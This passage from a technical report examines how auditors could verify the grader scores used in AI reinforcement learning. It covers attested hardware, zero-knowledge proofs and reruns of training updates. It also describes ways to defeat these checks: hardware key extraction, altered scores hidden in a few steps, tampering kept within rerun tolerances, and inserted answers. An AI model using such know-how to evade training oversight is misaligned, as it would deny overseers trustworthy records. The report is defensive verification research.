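| Network access | The approved program forwards calls to another grader | Measure a policy that blocks outgoing requests |
| Login, debugging and update rights | Someone changes the software after start-up | Switch them off in the measured configuration |

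Tsyrulnikov discusses adding decoding settings to a future version of the receipt. He says the settings would be only the program's own assertion, because an auditor usually cannot reproduce a reply exactly. That objection is weaker for a grader run in a deterministic mode, because an auditor can reproduce its replies.

Anyone who can edit the list of approved software can approve another grader, and later attestations of that grader will pass. The developer should therefore include the approved register values in its declaration and lodge a hash of them before the run.

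A matching register shows which program ran, but someone still has to establish what that program does. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed files and measured builds without reading each other's source code, but that high-assurance uses may need source review or reproducible builds. Auditing a grader seems to be a high-assurance use. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets a byte-for-byte identical file, so an auditor can connect the code they read to the hash in the register.

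### How companies do it now

Some companies already sell attested access to AI models. The AI company Cohere offers it for chat models and for "rerank" models, which score documents by relevance, according to its *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*. A rerank call is technically similar to a reward model call, because in both the caller sends text and gets back numbers.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes a program on the customer's side that obtains evidence about the server before sending any data, and refuses to connect if any check fails. On AMD machines, the program sends its own nonce and checks the evidence itself. On Intel machines, it accepts a token from an Intel service that has already checked the evidence, and the token expires within minutes. The server's file system is read-only, and a measured policy allows only approved programs to run. For its AMD machines,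 Cohere signs each version of the list of approved software and records it in a public log, which would make an unannounced change to the list easier to notice.

Cohere also has a web page that shows a server's attestation status, but it tells customers not to treat the page as proof, because nothing connects the page to the server that handled their request. A developer's dashboard of approved graders has the same problem, so the training program has to check the attestation on the connection it uses to send answers to the grader.

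In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's owner stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a server that has passed attestation. This prevents unapproved software from running the declared grader. Unapproved software could still run a different grader, so the training program still has to reject scores without valid receipts.

Another provider, Phala, runs an attested gateway that passes requests to models on other companies' servers. Phala's *Receipts and sessions* explains that each receipt contains hashes of the exact request and response, along with the result of the gateway's check on the model server. That result is the gateway's assertion, so an independent auditor also has to examine the evidence from the model server. Similarly, attesting the router that distributes grading calls would not be enough to show which grader answered.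 Phala's *Attestation report* warns customers not to rely on the source code version the gateway reports for itself, and tells them to get the list of approved software independently.

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell processors

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of Confidential.ai measured how much confidential computing slows a machine with eight B200 processors. Each comparison used the same machine, model and workload with the protection on and off.

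| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One processor, standard software, chat model | 34–39% |
| One processor, patched software | Under 1% at most loads, 6.5% in the worst test |
| Four processors, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% |
| Eight processors, same workload | About 3% |
| Eight processors, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | 14% |
| Training on eight processors, 16-bit | 10–13% |

Most of the slowdown came from communication; the protection hardly slowed the calculations. Each command to a graphics processor has to pass through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. The patched software let the processor keep working while the data moved. When a model runs on several processors, the traffic between them is also encrypted,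 and software cannot remove that delay.

Asad and Grunseid did not test a reward model, which reads a long text and returns one number. On eight processors, that workload resembles the 14% case more than the 3% case. A grader on a single processor has no traffic between processors to encrypt. A 72-billion-parameter grader in 16-bit numbers takes up about 144 GB and would fit in a B200's 183 GB of usable memory, so many graders could probably run with the smaller loss.

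These figures exclude the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine, but both happen only occasionally when a grader stays loaded for days. Asad and Grunseid also assumed, without testing, that the protection withstands attacks.

Confidential mode can affect replay because it disables the precise timing that some engines use to choose their fastest kernels. The same engine may then choose different kernels inside and outside the protected area. An auditor who wants exact matches on an ordinary machine should ask the developer to fix the choice of kernels in the declaration.

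### When the owner of the machine is under suspicion

Companies mostly sell confidential computing to customers who don't trust a cloud provider. In an audit of a training run, the developer may own the servers, employ the people who maintain them and have months of unsupervised access. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's design assumes an attacker who can control the operating system, intercept data between the chips or remove a graphics processor from its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside.

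In 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that someone with physical access to a machine could extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation statements. Whoever held an extracted key could sign a valid statement for software that never ran in a protected area. Another attack that year, Battering RAM, used a cheap device to get around the memory encryption of Intel and AMD processors. Intel and AMD responded to both attacks by saying that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

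An auditor can reduce this risk by having the grading servers kept in another company's data centre, or in a locked and monitored room. Before the run, the auditor can also record the identities of the permitted chips and then reject statements from any others, so that a key taken from a chip elsewhere is useless. Replaying a random sample is a separate check, because a forged statement doesn't make a substitute grader's score match the declared grader's.

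Software inside the protected area can also have flaws. Gu and colleagues cite a series of weaknesses that researchers found in AMD's and Intel's systems, which the makers have to fix with firmware updates. Because the protected virtual machine controls the graphics processor, breaking into that machine defeats the protection of both. If a new weakness comes to light during a run, the developer has to update the firmware and attest every server again. Cohere's service treats out-of-date Intel firmware as a warning rather than a failure, so an auditor needs to decide beforehand which versions to accept.

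Much of NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out parts of the design from patents and intercepted messages between components. NVIDIA had also given conflicting public accounts of which part of the chip produces the attestation report. This may be harmless, since both parts are inside the trusted boundary, but it means outsiders have to trust what NVIDIA says about much of the system.

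When the grader is a test suite, it runs code written by the model in training, so putting the whole grader in one TEE would put that code there too. A TEE keeps administrators out but doesn't isolate the programs inside it from each other. The test suite should therefore run the model's code in a second, isolated environment with no access to the signing key or the scoring rule.

Attestation also doesn't cover calls that never reach the server. If attested servers scored 98% of the episodes and an ordinary server scored the rest, every receipt would still be valid. Prem, another provider of attested AI services, tells customers that attestation does not prove every detail of scheduling and load balancing. Tsyrulnikov warns that a log cannot detect a receipt that nobody submitted. To find the missing 2%, an auditor has to match the receipts against the training program's numbered calls. The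 auditor also needs separate evidence that the optimiser used the scores.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the grader should have received a text. In the faults that Anthropic disclosed, reward code sent the grader reasoning that the code was meant to withhold. If such code ran outside the protected area, the grader would sign an accurate receipt for an input it should not have received. Moving the code that builds the prompt into the protected area would let an auditor check it along with the grader.

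When a judge searches the web, trusted hardware can supply some of the evidence that replay lacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trusted computer can show that a program fetched data from a particular site, but not that the site was correct.

### Proving a score without revealing the grader

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a committed grader gives a certain score to a certain input, without revealing the weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware or repeat the whole computation. The security depends on mathematics and on the program that translates the grader into equations, and the auditor still has to check that program.

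The basic idea is that checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Suppose a server reports that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 2  0 |    C = |  4  4 |
    | 3  4 |        | 1  2 |        | 10  8 |
```

The checker picks two random numbers, for example r = (3, 5). Multiplying B by r gives (6, 13), and multiplying A by that vector gives (32, 70). Multiplying C by r also gives (32, 70), so C passes. If the last entry of C had been 9, the last multiplication would have given (32, 75) and C would have failed. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. A wrong C can still pass for some choices of r, but this is very unlikely if the checker draws the numbers from a large enough range.

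Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also hide the weights and the intermediate values. For functions that simple equations cannot express, they look up values in a public table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with hashes. Wang calculates that a false proof for a 32-layer model would pass with a probability of about 3 in 10^37. The auditor can receive just a hash of the input, so a developer could keep both the weights and the training answers private.

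In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the prover commits to the grader's weights before the auditor chooses the test inputs. In a grading audit, as with replay, a random draw would select the scores to prove after the developer had lodged the log. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) calls a related approach "predict, then prove". The model answers at normal speed, and the prover generates the slower proof later or only when someone challenges an answer, so training would not have to wait for the proofs.

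### The cost of a proof in 2024 and 2026

According to figures cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a 2024 system called zkLLM needed 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of the input through the network) for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model that took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it.

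In October 2026 Liang and colleagues reported proving times of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The 131 seconds is about a sixth of the 2024 figure, but the two are not directly comparable. They timed only the network's main operations, on inputs of 512 tokens, so a complete proof could take longer. The prover also has to commit to the weights once for each version of the grader.

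Other recent systems are slower. Wang projects that proving the layers of GPT-2 Small one after another would take about 14 minutes, and that model has only 124 million parameters. Wang proposes the method for audits and sampled checks but rules out using it for live conversation.

Even at 131 seconds, a proof takes far longer than scoring. A forward pass through 13 billion parameters on 512 tokens takes roughly 13 trillion arithmetic operations. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about 0.03 seconds, so the proof takes about 4,000 times as long.

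*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also presents a much faster method. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, then opens only those along a path through the network. In the test, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. Each proof is about 3.4 MB and reveals some of the weights, so 30,000 proofs would take up about 100 GB and expose part of the grader. One path covers only part of the computation, so a single check gives weaker evidence than a full proof.

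### Why reward models suit proofs better than judges

A learned reward model needs only one forward pass for each score. A judge that writes an explanation needs one for every token, and South and colleagues note that such models require a separate proof for each token. At 131 seconds per proof, proving a 200-token reply one token at a time would take more than seven hours. The proofs can be generated in parallel because the judge has already written the whole reply when proving starts. A judge that replies with a single mark would take little more computation to prove than a reward model.

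Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would take 23 days to make the commitments for a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to prove it. The 23-day figure is based on making a new commitment for every token, but a prover can commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment. A prover could in principle save more time by running the finished reply through the network in one pass, which gives every token's probabilities at once. The proof would then also have to cover how the judge chose each token.

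Rounding is a further difficulty for judges. Liang and colleagues avoid ordinary floating-point arithmetic by applying the proof to a copy of the model with integer weights. A reward model's copy may give a slightly different score from the logged one, so the auditor needs a tolerance. A judge's copy may choose a different token when two are nearly tied, and the proof would then fail even though the declared judge wrote the reply. A developer could avoid both problems by declaring the integer version as the grader and using it throughout the run. This would also remove one of the main causes of mismatches in replay, because integer sums are the same in any order.

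With a reward model of this kind, every proof should expose a wrong score, so d, the chance that checking a substituted score exposes it, is close to 1. These are the times for one proving machine at the speeds that Liang and colleagues reported:

| Scores proved | Substitution rate detected with 95% confidence | 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3–5 hours | 11 hours |
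| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.4–2 days | 4.5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 14–20 days | 45 days |

Fifty machines could do the largest job in about a day, and it would cost about $3,300 if each machine were one processor rented at $3 an hour. But proving every score in a run of R1-Zero's size would take one machine 22 years.

If proving time grew in proportion to answer length, 30,000 answers of 8,192 tokens would take 16 times as long, or about two years on one machine. A large developer with hundreds of machines could still do this, but replay would do the same checking at a tiny fraction of the cost. The main reason to use proofs is that the developer refuses to let anyone else hold or run the grader.

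### Choosing between hardware, proofs and replay

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | Chip makers, the measured software, nobody having tampered with the machines | The mathematics and the proof software | The auditor's own copy of the grader and machine |
| Who needs the weights | Only the protected server | Only the developer | The auditor, or a machine the auditor trusts |
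| Cost | About 1–3% of speed if well configured, sometimes 14% or more | Minutes per score for a large reward model | About one grader call per score |
| Practical coverage | Every call that reaches the server | A sample | A sample, or every call for a cheap grader |
| Identity | Yes, if the measured code hashes what it loads | Yes, for each proved score | Only through a matching score or fingerprint |
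| Input | Shows which text the grader read | Ties the score to the logged text | Ties the score to the logged text |
| Computation | Yes | Yes, for each proved score | Yes, within the tolerance |
| Completeness | No | No | No |
| Use | No | No | No |

For most runs, using attested hardware for every call and replaying a random sample of calls works better than doing either alone. The hardware covers the calls that the sample misses. Replay can expose a forged attestation, provided the auditor runs it on a machine the developer doesn't control.

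Hardware can also help when the developer won't give the auditor the weights. The developer can send the encrypted weights to a protected server in the auditor's building and release the key once the server has passed attestation. The auditor can then run the grader but can't read the weights through ordinary access, and the developer can't alter the new scores. Here the developer bears the physical risk, because an auditor who broke into the machine could steal the grader. Putting the server on premises that neither side controls would reduce the risk for both.

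## How can an auditor tell that the logged scores are the ones that trained the model?

A grading server can sign the declared grader's score for every episode while the training program trains on different numbers. Replay, attested grading servers and proofs of individual scores would all miss this, because they cover only the grader and not the optimiser. The most direct check is to load a copy of the model saved just before an update, redo the update with the signed scores, and compare the result with the copy saved just afterwards. Researchers have tested similar checks on language models of up to 14 billion parameters, but mainly on fixed datasets, so it isn't clear how well the checks would work on a large reinforcement learning run.

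### Where the numbers can change

A training program may rescale rewards, add bonuses, drop episodes, rearrange the groups or make extra updates that never reach the log. Most of this can be normal engineering, so an update may depend on more than the grader even when the developer is honest. *ReSyn* (2026), which describes a way to generate reasoning tasks, notes that developers sometimes supplement the checker's score with a reward for the answer's format. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes updates that include a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a term for predicting pretraining text, and a small share of supervised examples.

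The table below shows how much these changes matter for Verma's four answers. In every row, the grading service has signed scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the original answers.

| What the training program does | Rewards it uses | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the signed scores | 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Doubles every reward | 2, 0, 0, 2 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Changes the second reward to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.58, +0.58, −1.73, +0.58 |
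| Adds a bonus of 0.5 to the second answer | 1, 0.5, 0, 1 | +0.90, −0.30, −1.51, +0.90 |
| Drops the second answer | 1, none, 0, 1 | +0.71, none, −1.41, +0.71 |
| Swaps the fourth answer for a wrong one from another group | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

Doubling the rewards doesn't change the advantages, because DeepSeek's formula divides by the spread of the rewards. Each of the other changes alters the advantage of every answer left in the group. When the program drops or swaps an answer, every reward it uses is still a score from the declared grader, so an auditor who compared rewards with receipts one at a time would find nothing wrong. The log therefore has to record which answers made up each group.

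The auditor also needs to know the update rule. *PROBE* (2026), a study of auditing whether AI agents comply with policies, trained on the same episodes with three update rules. Recalibrating the rewards changed the results for two of the rules but not for the third, direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers.

### Recomputing the arithmetic

The check that takes the least compute starts from the signed receipts. The auditor applies the declared bonuses, penalties and grouping, computes the advantages, and compares them with those the training program logged. A run of R1-Zero's size has 332,800 groups of 16, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds, so the auditor can check them all instead of sampling.

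The declaration has to be precise for this to work. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. If 16 answers are tied and one answer's score rises by 0.01, its advantage is +3.87 without the constant, but +0.91 if the constant is 0.0001.

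The same advantage can also have different effects on the model. In the update rule in that paper, each token contributes:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2, A is +1, and a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.26 since the model wrote it. Then ρ is 1.3, which is clipped to 1.2, and the token has no further effect on the update. If someone changed the recorded 0.20 to 0.24, ρ would be about 1.08 and the update would raise the token's probability further, even though the score and the advantage were unchanged. The log therefore has to include the original token probabilities.

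Recomputing the advantages exposes undeclared bonuses, missing answers and mistakes in grouping. However, it only compares one record with another, so a dishonest training program could pass the check by logging the correct advantages and giving the optimiser different ones.

### Tying each batch to the weights

To find out what the optimiser did, the auditor needs the model's state before and after the update. That state includes the optimiser's own memory, such as running averages of past gradients (the directions in which earlier batches pushed the weights), because the same batch can produce a different update if that memory differs. For each step t, the developer can lodge one hash:

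u_t = H(H(state before) ‖ batch root ‖ H(state after))

The batch root is the root of a hash tree over the answers, receipts, original token probabilities and group assignments. Each step must start from the state the previous step produced. The first state must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the developer releases. The developer can then hide an extra update only inside a recorded step, and rerunning that step should reveal it. *OVIG* links its checkpoints, or saved states, in the same way.

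The hashes take up almost no space, but the states take up a great deal. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang calculated in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 GB. For a model of that size, keeping a copy for each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take 8.4 million GB, not counting the optimiser's memory.

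One proposal is to keep only the most recent copies, about 81,000 GB for 100 steps. This works if the auditor picks random steps to check soon after the developer lodges each hash. To check older steps later, the developer would have to keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the states between them. Training would have to be deterministic, or the recomputed states would not match the lodged hashes.

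### How many updates to rerun

For each chosen step, the auditor loads the earlier state, takes the scores from the signed receipts, applies the declared rules and runs the optimiser once. The scores shouldn't come from the training program's own files, because those are the numbers in doubt. The log already contains the answers, so the auditor doesn't have to generate them again.

Suppose the training program altered 530 scores, or 0.01% of the total, at random points in a run of R1-Zero's size. About 5% of the steps would contain at least one altered score. If rerunning a step always exposes any altered score in it, rerunning 59 steps gives a 95% chance of finding one. Those steps are only 0.6% of the run's updates, but they contain about 30,000 answers, as many as an auditor would have to replay to find a substitute grader used at the same rate.

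Changes are harder to find when they are concentrated in a few steps. All 530 altered scores could fit into two steps, and the auditor would then have to rerun about 8,100 of the 10,400 steps for the same 95% chance of finding one. Someone who concentrated the changes would probably gain less from them, because the update rule limits how far any one batch moves the model.

A rerun also has to be precise enough to reveal a single altered score among 512. *OVIG* provides indirect evidence that this is feasible. When a provider secretly dropped a tenth of each batch while training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, the resulting differences averaged about 39,000 times the tolerance. One answer is about 0.2% of a batch of 512, so if the difference shrank in proportion, it would still be several hundred times the tolerance. Reinforcement learning gradients may be noisier, so an auditor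 should measure the effect of altering one score on the actual training system before relying on this estimate. A very small change to an advantage could still fall within the tolerance.

### Counting tokens and processor time

An auditor can also check whether the recorded work accounts for the time the hardware was in use. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens each, or about 21 billion tokens. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. The whole run would need about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which is about 8,300 processor-hours if each processor performs 400 trillion operations per second.

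If the cluster's records show 20,000 hours, the developer has to explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, because processors usually run well below full speed while generating text and often wait for the longest answer in a batch. In this example, repeating 1% of the updates would take only about 62 processor-hours, far too little to notice. Counting hours could therefore reveal an unlogged second training phase, but not a handful of extra updates.

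The tokens are easier to reconcile. Every token the optimiser trained on should belong to a logged answer or to declared supervised data, and the number of tokens in each step should match the batch size. The times when witnesses received the hashes also limit how much work could have happened between two steps.

All these figures are more convincing if some come from outside the developer's control. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose network taps, devices that hash the traffic between machines during training. They point out that without an independent record like this, a developer could fabricate consistent records of a computation that never happened. Their design also adds each step's operations to a running total and rejects any step that takes the total over a declared limit. The taps would miss traffic between processors inside one machine.

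### Earlier attempts to verify training

Researchers worked on rerunning training updates before anyone applied the idea to graders. In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the segments and accepts each one if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones, with a margin for rounding differences between machines. Nguyen and colleagues explain that later researchers found ways to construct records that pass the check with less computing time than honest training takes.

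An insider may not care about saving computing time, so how much they can change within the margin matters more. *OVIG* tested this by pushing models towards chosen wrong answers as strongly as a distance check allowed. For Qwen3-4B, the attack never succeeded when each check covered one step, but it succeeded on 31% of targets when each check covered 400 steps and on all of them at 2,000. For an image classifier, it succeeded on 60% of targets even when each check covered one step.

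Testing the finished model would have been an inadequate substitute. In another *OVIG* experiment, an attacker changed all ten of the Qwen3-4B predictions they targeted, but the model's overall accuracy moved by only 0.024 percentage points.

A training transcript is a fuller record that includes the data, code, settings and checkpoints. In 2023 Choi and colleagues proposed checking transcripts partly by looking for signs that a model had briefly memorised the data it had supposedly just seen. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh object in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that this memorisation may not always occur and that the method works only for supervised learning.

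A method published in 2024 uses binary search to settle disputes between a trainer and an auditor. The auditor repeats the whole training run, and both sides store their checkpoints in hash trees. If the roots differ, they compare hashes further down the trees to find the first step where they disagree. For 10,400 steps, this takes about 14 comparisons. A judge then reruns only the disputed step, which also protects an honest trainer against a false accusation.

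The search fails if rounding differences change every checkpoint. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compute at a higher precision than the model needs, round the results regularly, and record some of the rounding directions. Suppose both sides round to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.499 while the auditor gets 2.501. They would normally continue with 2 and 3, but if the trainer has recorded "down", the auditor also uses 2. The trainer must not record a direction when the result is very close to a whole number. If the trainer had 2.001 and the auditor had 1.999, rounding down would give the auditor 1.

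This method produced identical results across three types of NVIDIA processor when training a 23-million-parameter image classifier and the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Those models are tiny by current standards, and repeating an entire run takes a lot of computation. Srivastava and colleagues did not test the method on reinforcement learning.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems rerun less of the training. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which the auditor repeats each update for only the last layers of the model and compares the weights. It was tested on supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. For most of the models tested, the check detected an update in which 10% of the batch was poisoned. It also detected one to three extra updates when only a single update was reported.

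That sensitivity is encouraging for finding extra updates but may be too coarse to find individual altered scores, since one altered answer in 512 is far less than 10% of a batch. Detection also became less reliable when the auditor checked several steps at once, because errors built up in the layers the auditor had left unchanged. Seddik and colleagues say the method assumes identical hardware and still needs testing on larger models and in reinforcement learning.

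*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model but never see its weights. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps, and hashes the values that pass between blocks. After training, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the company's premises reruns them. An auditor could use this method to check a developer's updates without receiving the model.

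AFTUNE is weak against brief tampering. If someone modifies 10% of the parameters at one step, checking half the blocks gives only a 50–75% chance of detection, depending on block size. Altered scores should be easier to locate, because rewards enter the calculation at the model's output. Only the block containing the last layers would fail a rerun against the signed scores, because the blocks below it would correctly process the wrong gradient they received. An auditor could therefore concentrate on the last block at each step and check a smaller sample of the others for different kinds of tampering.

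Storage would be a problem in a long training run. For a 14-billion-parameter model, AFTUNE stored at least 179 GB for every 2,048 training samples. If storage grew in proportion, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers would need about 465,000 GB, and probably more because reasoning models write long answers.

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights because adjustments during an update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. The verifier reruns an interval of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch at both the rerun endpoint and the provider's endpoint. A single overall distance can miss a large change in a few parameters, so *OVIG* compares the distribution of differences across all the parameters with honest reruns on ten types of processor.

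The method detected every attack it was tested against, including one that tried to stay within the tolerance by adjusting its strength. That attack passed some checks, but only when it was too weak to change any of the targeted predictions. Honest steps failed less than 0.5% of the time under a fixed configuration. The 14.3% overhead was measured while training one layer of Qwen3-4B (24.9 million parameters), so it may not apply to a full model. *OVIG* also does not cover attacks on the optimiser's memory.

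The 14.3% figure depends on intervals of 2,000 steps in a run of a million. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would make only six such intervals, and rerunning one would repeat up to a fifth of all the updates. Checking single steps is better suited to reinforcement learning runs like R1-Zero's, which have fewer, larger steps, even though the developer has to save more checkpoints.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update in a signed chain and rerun about 1% of them during training. Instead of hashing all the weights each time, their program multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. It almost always detected undeclared training data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. Rerunning 1% of R1-Zero's steps would mean 104 reruns, which would give a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of the 530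 scattered scores if every affected step failed the check.

The main weakness for an audit of insiders is that the signing program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make tampering difficult and assume that the trainer cannot forge its output. Someone with months of access might be able to, and running the program on attested hardware would protect it better. Their experiments covered only pretraining, but they say the method works for any self-contained update rule. A reinforcement learning update should qualify if its recorded inputs include the scores and original token probabilities.

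SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, combines reruns with statistics on each step's gradients. One statistic measures how consistently the gradient points in one direction. If someone reverses the sign of a share s of the gradient, the statistic falls to (1 − 2s)² of its normal value. Reversing 10% reduces it to 64%, which an auditor might notice, but reversing 0.01% leaves it at 99.96%. These statistics could reveal a large error in the sign of the advantages, but a few altered scores would have almost no effect on them.

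| System | What the auditor reruns | Largest model | Training in the main tests | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Last layers of a step | 1.5 billion parameters | Supervised fine-tuning | Up to 3 times faster than the original step |
| AFTUNE | A few layers over a few steps | 14 billion | Fine-tuning | 11–28% more training time at that size |
| *OVIG* | Intervals of 1 to several thousand steps | 4 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% more computation when rerunning 5% |
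| Training Witnesses | About 1% of steps | 2 billion | Pretraining | Up to 19% more time |
| SciCheck | Random short segments | 500,000 | Small networks on fixed data | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| Zero-knowledge proposal | Sampled values within a step | None yet | None, designed for pretraining | Estimated at 2–10% of training cost |

The zero-knowledge proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let a developer prove that an update was correct without showing the auditor the model. The developer would hash selected intermediate values during training. When challenged, it would rerun a step and prove that randomly chosen values follow from the declared procedure. If 1% of the values in a matrix were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal an error. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic that the processors performed, unlike score proofs that use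 an integer copy of the model.

At the speed they assume, 1,024 processors would need about seven hours to prove one step of a 405-billion-parameter model, or about 17 days for the 59 steps in the earlier example. They estimate that a working version is about three years away. The greatest technical risk is that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for the backward pass (the part of training that computes the gradients) of a full language model.

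### What reinforcement learning adds

A developer can hash the dataset before an ordinary training run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer has to hash each batch as it appears. To check whether the optimiser used the signed scores, an auditor can treat the logged answers as given and rerun only the update.

Checking whether the model wrote the answers is a separate task. An insider could insert prepared answers that the declared grader rates highly. All the scores would be correct, but the model would learn from text it had not produced. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording the random seed for every answer so that an auditor can regenerate it. Checking activation fingerprints, as in *INTELLECT-2*, takes less computation.

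Many training systems generate answers with a slightly older copy of the model so that processors don't sit idle during each update. The log then has to record which version generated each answer, because an auditor who reran the update with token probabilities from the wrong version would get a mismatch even if the developer had been honest. The declaration should also limit how old that version may be. *OVIG* treats a different kind of stale update as an attack, in which a provider reuses a gradient computed at an earlier step. When only the answers are old, the gradient still comes from the current model.

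A run often also uses one set of machines and programs to write answers and another to train the model. The two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The auditor should use the probabilities that the training program received and test separately whether they match the model that wrote the answer.

Deterministic training would make the reruns exact, but its overhead depends on how the developer divides the model among processors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of its weights stored on each of eight processors. When several processors share the work of a single layer, current deterministic settings can reduce communication speed by 64–89%. For mixture-of-experts models, the developer also has to record which sub-networks processed each token.

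Even deterministic software can give a wrong result if a processor makes an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 processor-hours. The 8,300-hour run described above would probably have at most one, so several failed reruns would need another explanation. A run of 10 million processor-hours could have hundreds, and someone could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

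Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list reinforcement learning as an open problem for their design. Besides the answers and their seeds, a proof would have to cover the grader, the reference model used to penalize drift, and the clipping applied to each token. They recommend starting with maths and programming tasks like those used for DeepSeek-R1, where fixed rules determine the reward, so there is no learned reward model to verify.

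## What would an audit of one whole run look like, and who could carry it out?

If something other than the declared graders scored 0.01% of the calls in a large run, an auditor who combined these checks would have about a 95% chance of detecting it. The replays would use about 0.3% of the run's grading compute. Deciding who does the work is harder, because people whom the developer's executives cannot overrule have to hold some of the keys, run the replays and judge the mismatches.

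### A hypothetical run with 10 million grader calls

This example run and all its results are invented. A developer trains a model for 25 days in 2,500 updates. Each update uses 250 tasks with 16 answers each, and every answer gets one grader call, for a total of 10 million calls. A reward model scores 6 million answers, an AI judge scores 1 million against a rubric, and test programs check the remaining 3 million, which are code.

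Before the run, the developer files a declaration with five outside witnesses. It contains the hashes of all three graders, the rule that assigns each task to a grader, the arithmetic that turns scores into advantages, and the planned number of calls. The graders run in deterministic mode on listed processors, so recomputed scores must match the recorded ones exactly. A failed call gets up to three attempts, after which the run stops rather than switching to a fallback grader. The declaration also sets the audit rules, including how long the developer has to explain a mismatch.

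The auditor uses this time to measure d, the chance that one replay exposes a substituted score. The auditor makes several altered graders, such as a lightly retrained reward model and a judge with an edited rubric, and has them score 300 answers. If replay exposes all 300 substituted scores, the auditor can be 95% confident that d is at least 99% for those kinds of alterations.

After every update, the developer lodges a root covering the 4,000 new log entries and the hashes of the training state before and after the update. Seconds later, the next value from a public randomness beacon determines the sample. Each grader call has a 0.3% chance of being selected, which gives about 12 calls per update and 30,000 over the whole run. Each update has a 2.4% chance of being rerun, which gives about 60 reruns.

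Because the draw follows so quickly, the developer can delete most training states almost at once. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one state takes about 1,000 GB if the weights and the optimiser's memory need 14 bytes per parameter. Keeping the states before and after 60 updates takes about 120,000 GB, compared with 2.5 million GB for keeping every state.

After the last update, the auditor draws more calls from any kind of task with fewer than 100 in the sample. The auditor also matches all 10 million call numbers with their receipts and recomputes the advantages for all 625,000 groups. Finally, someone reads 100 random grader inputs in full to check that the graders received only what the developer had declared.

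### When a replay disagrees

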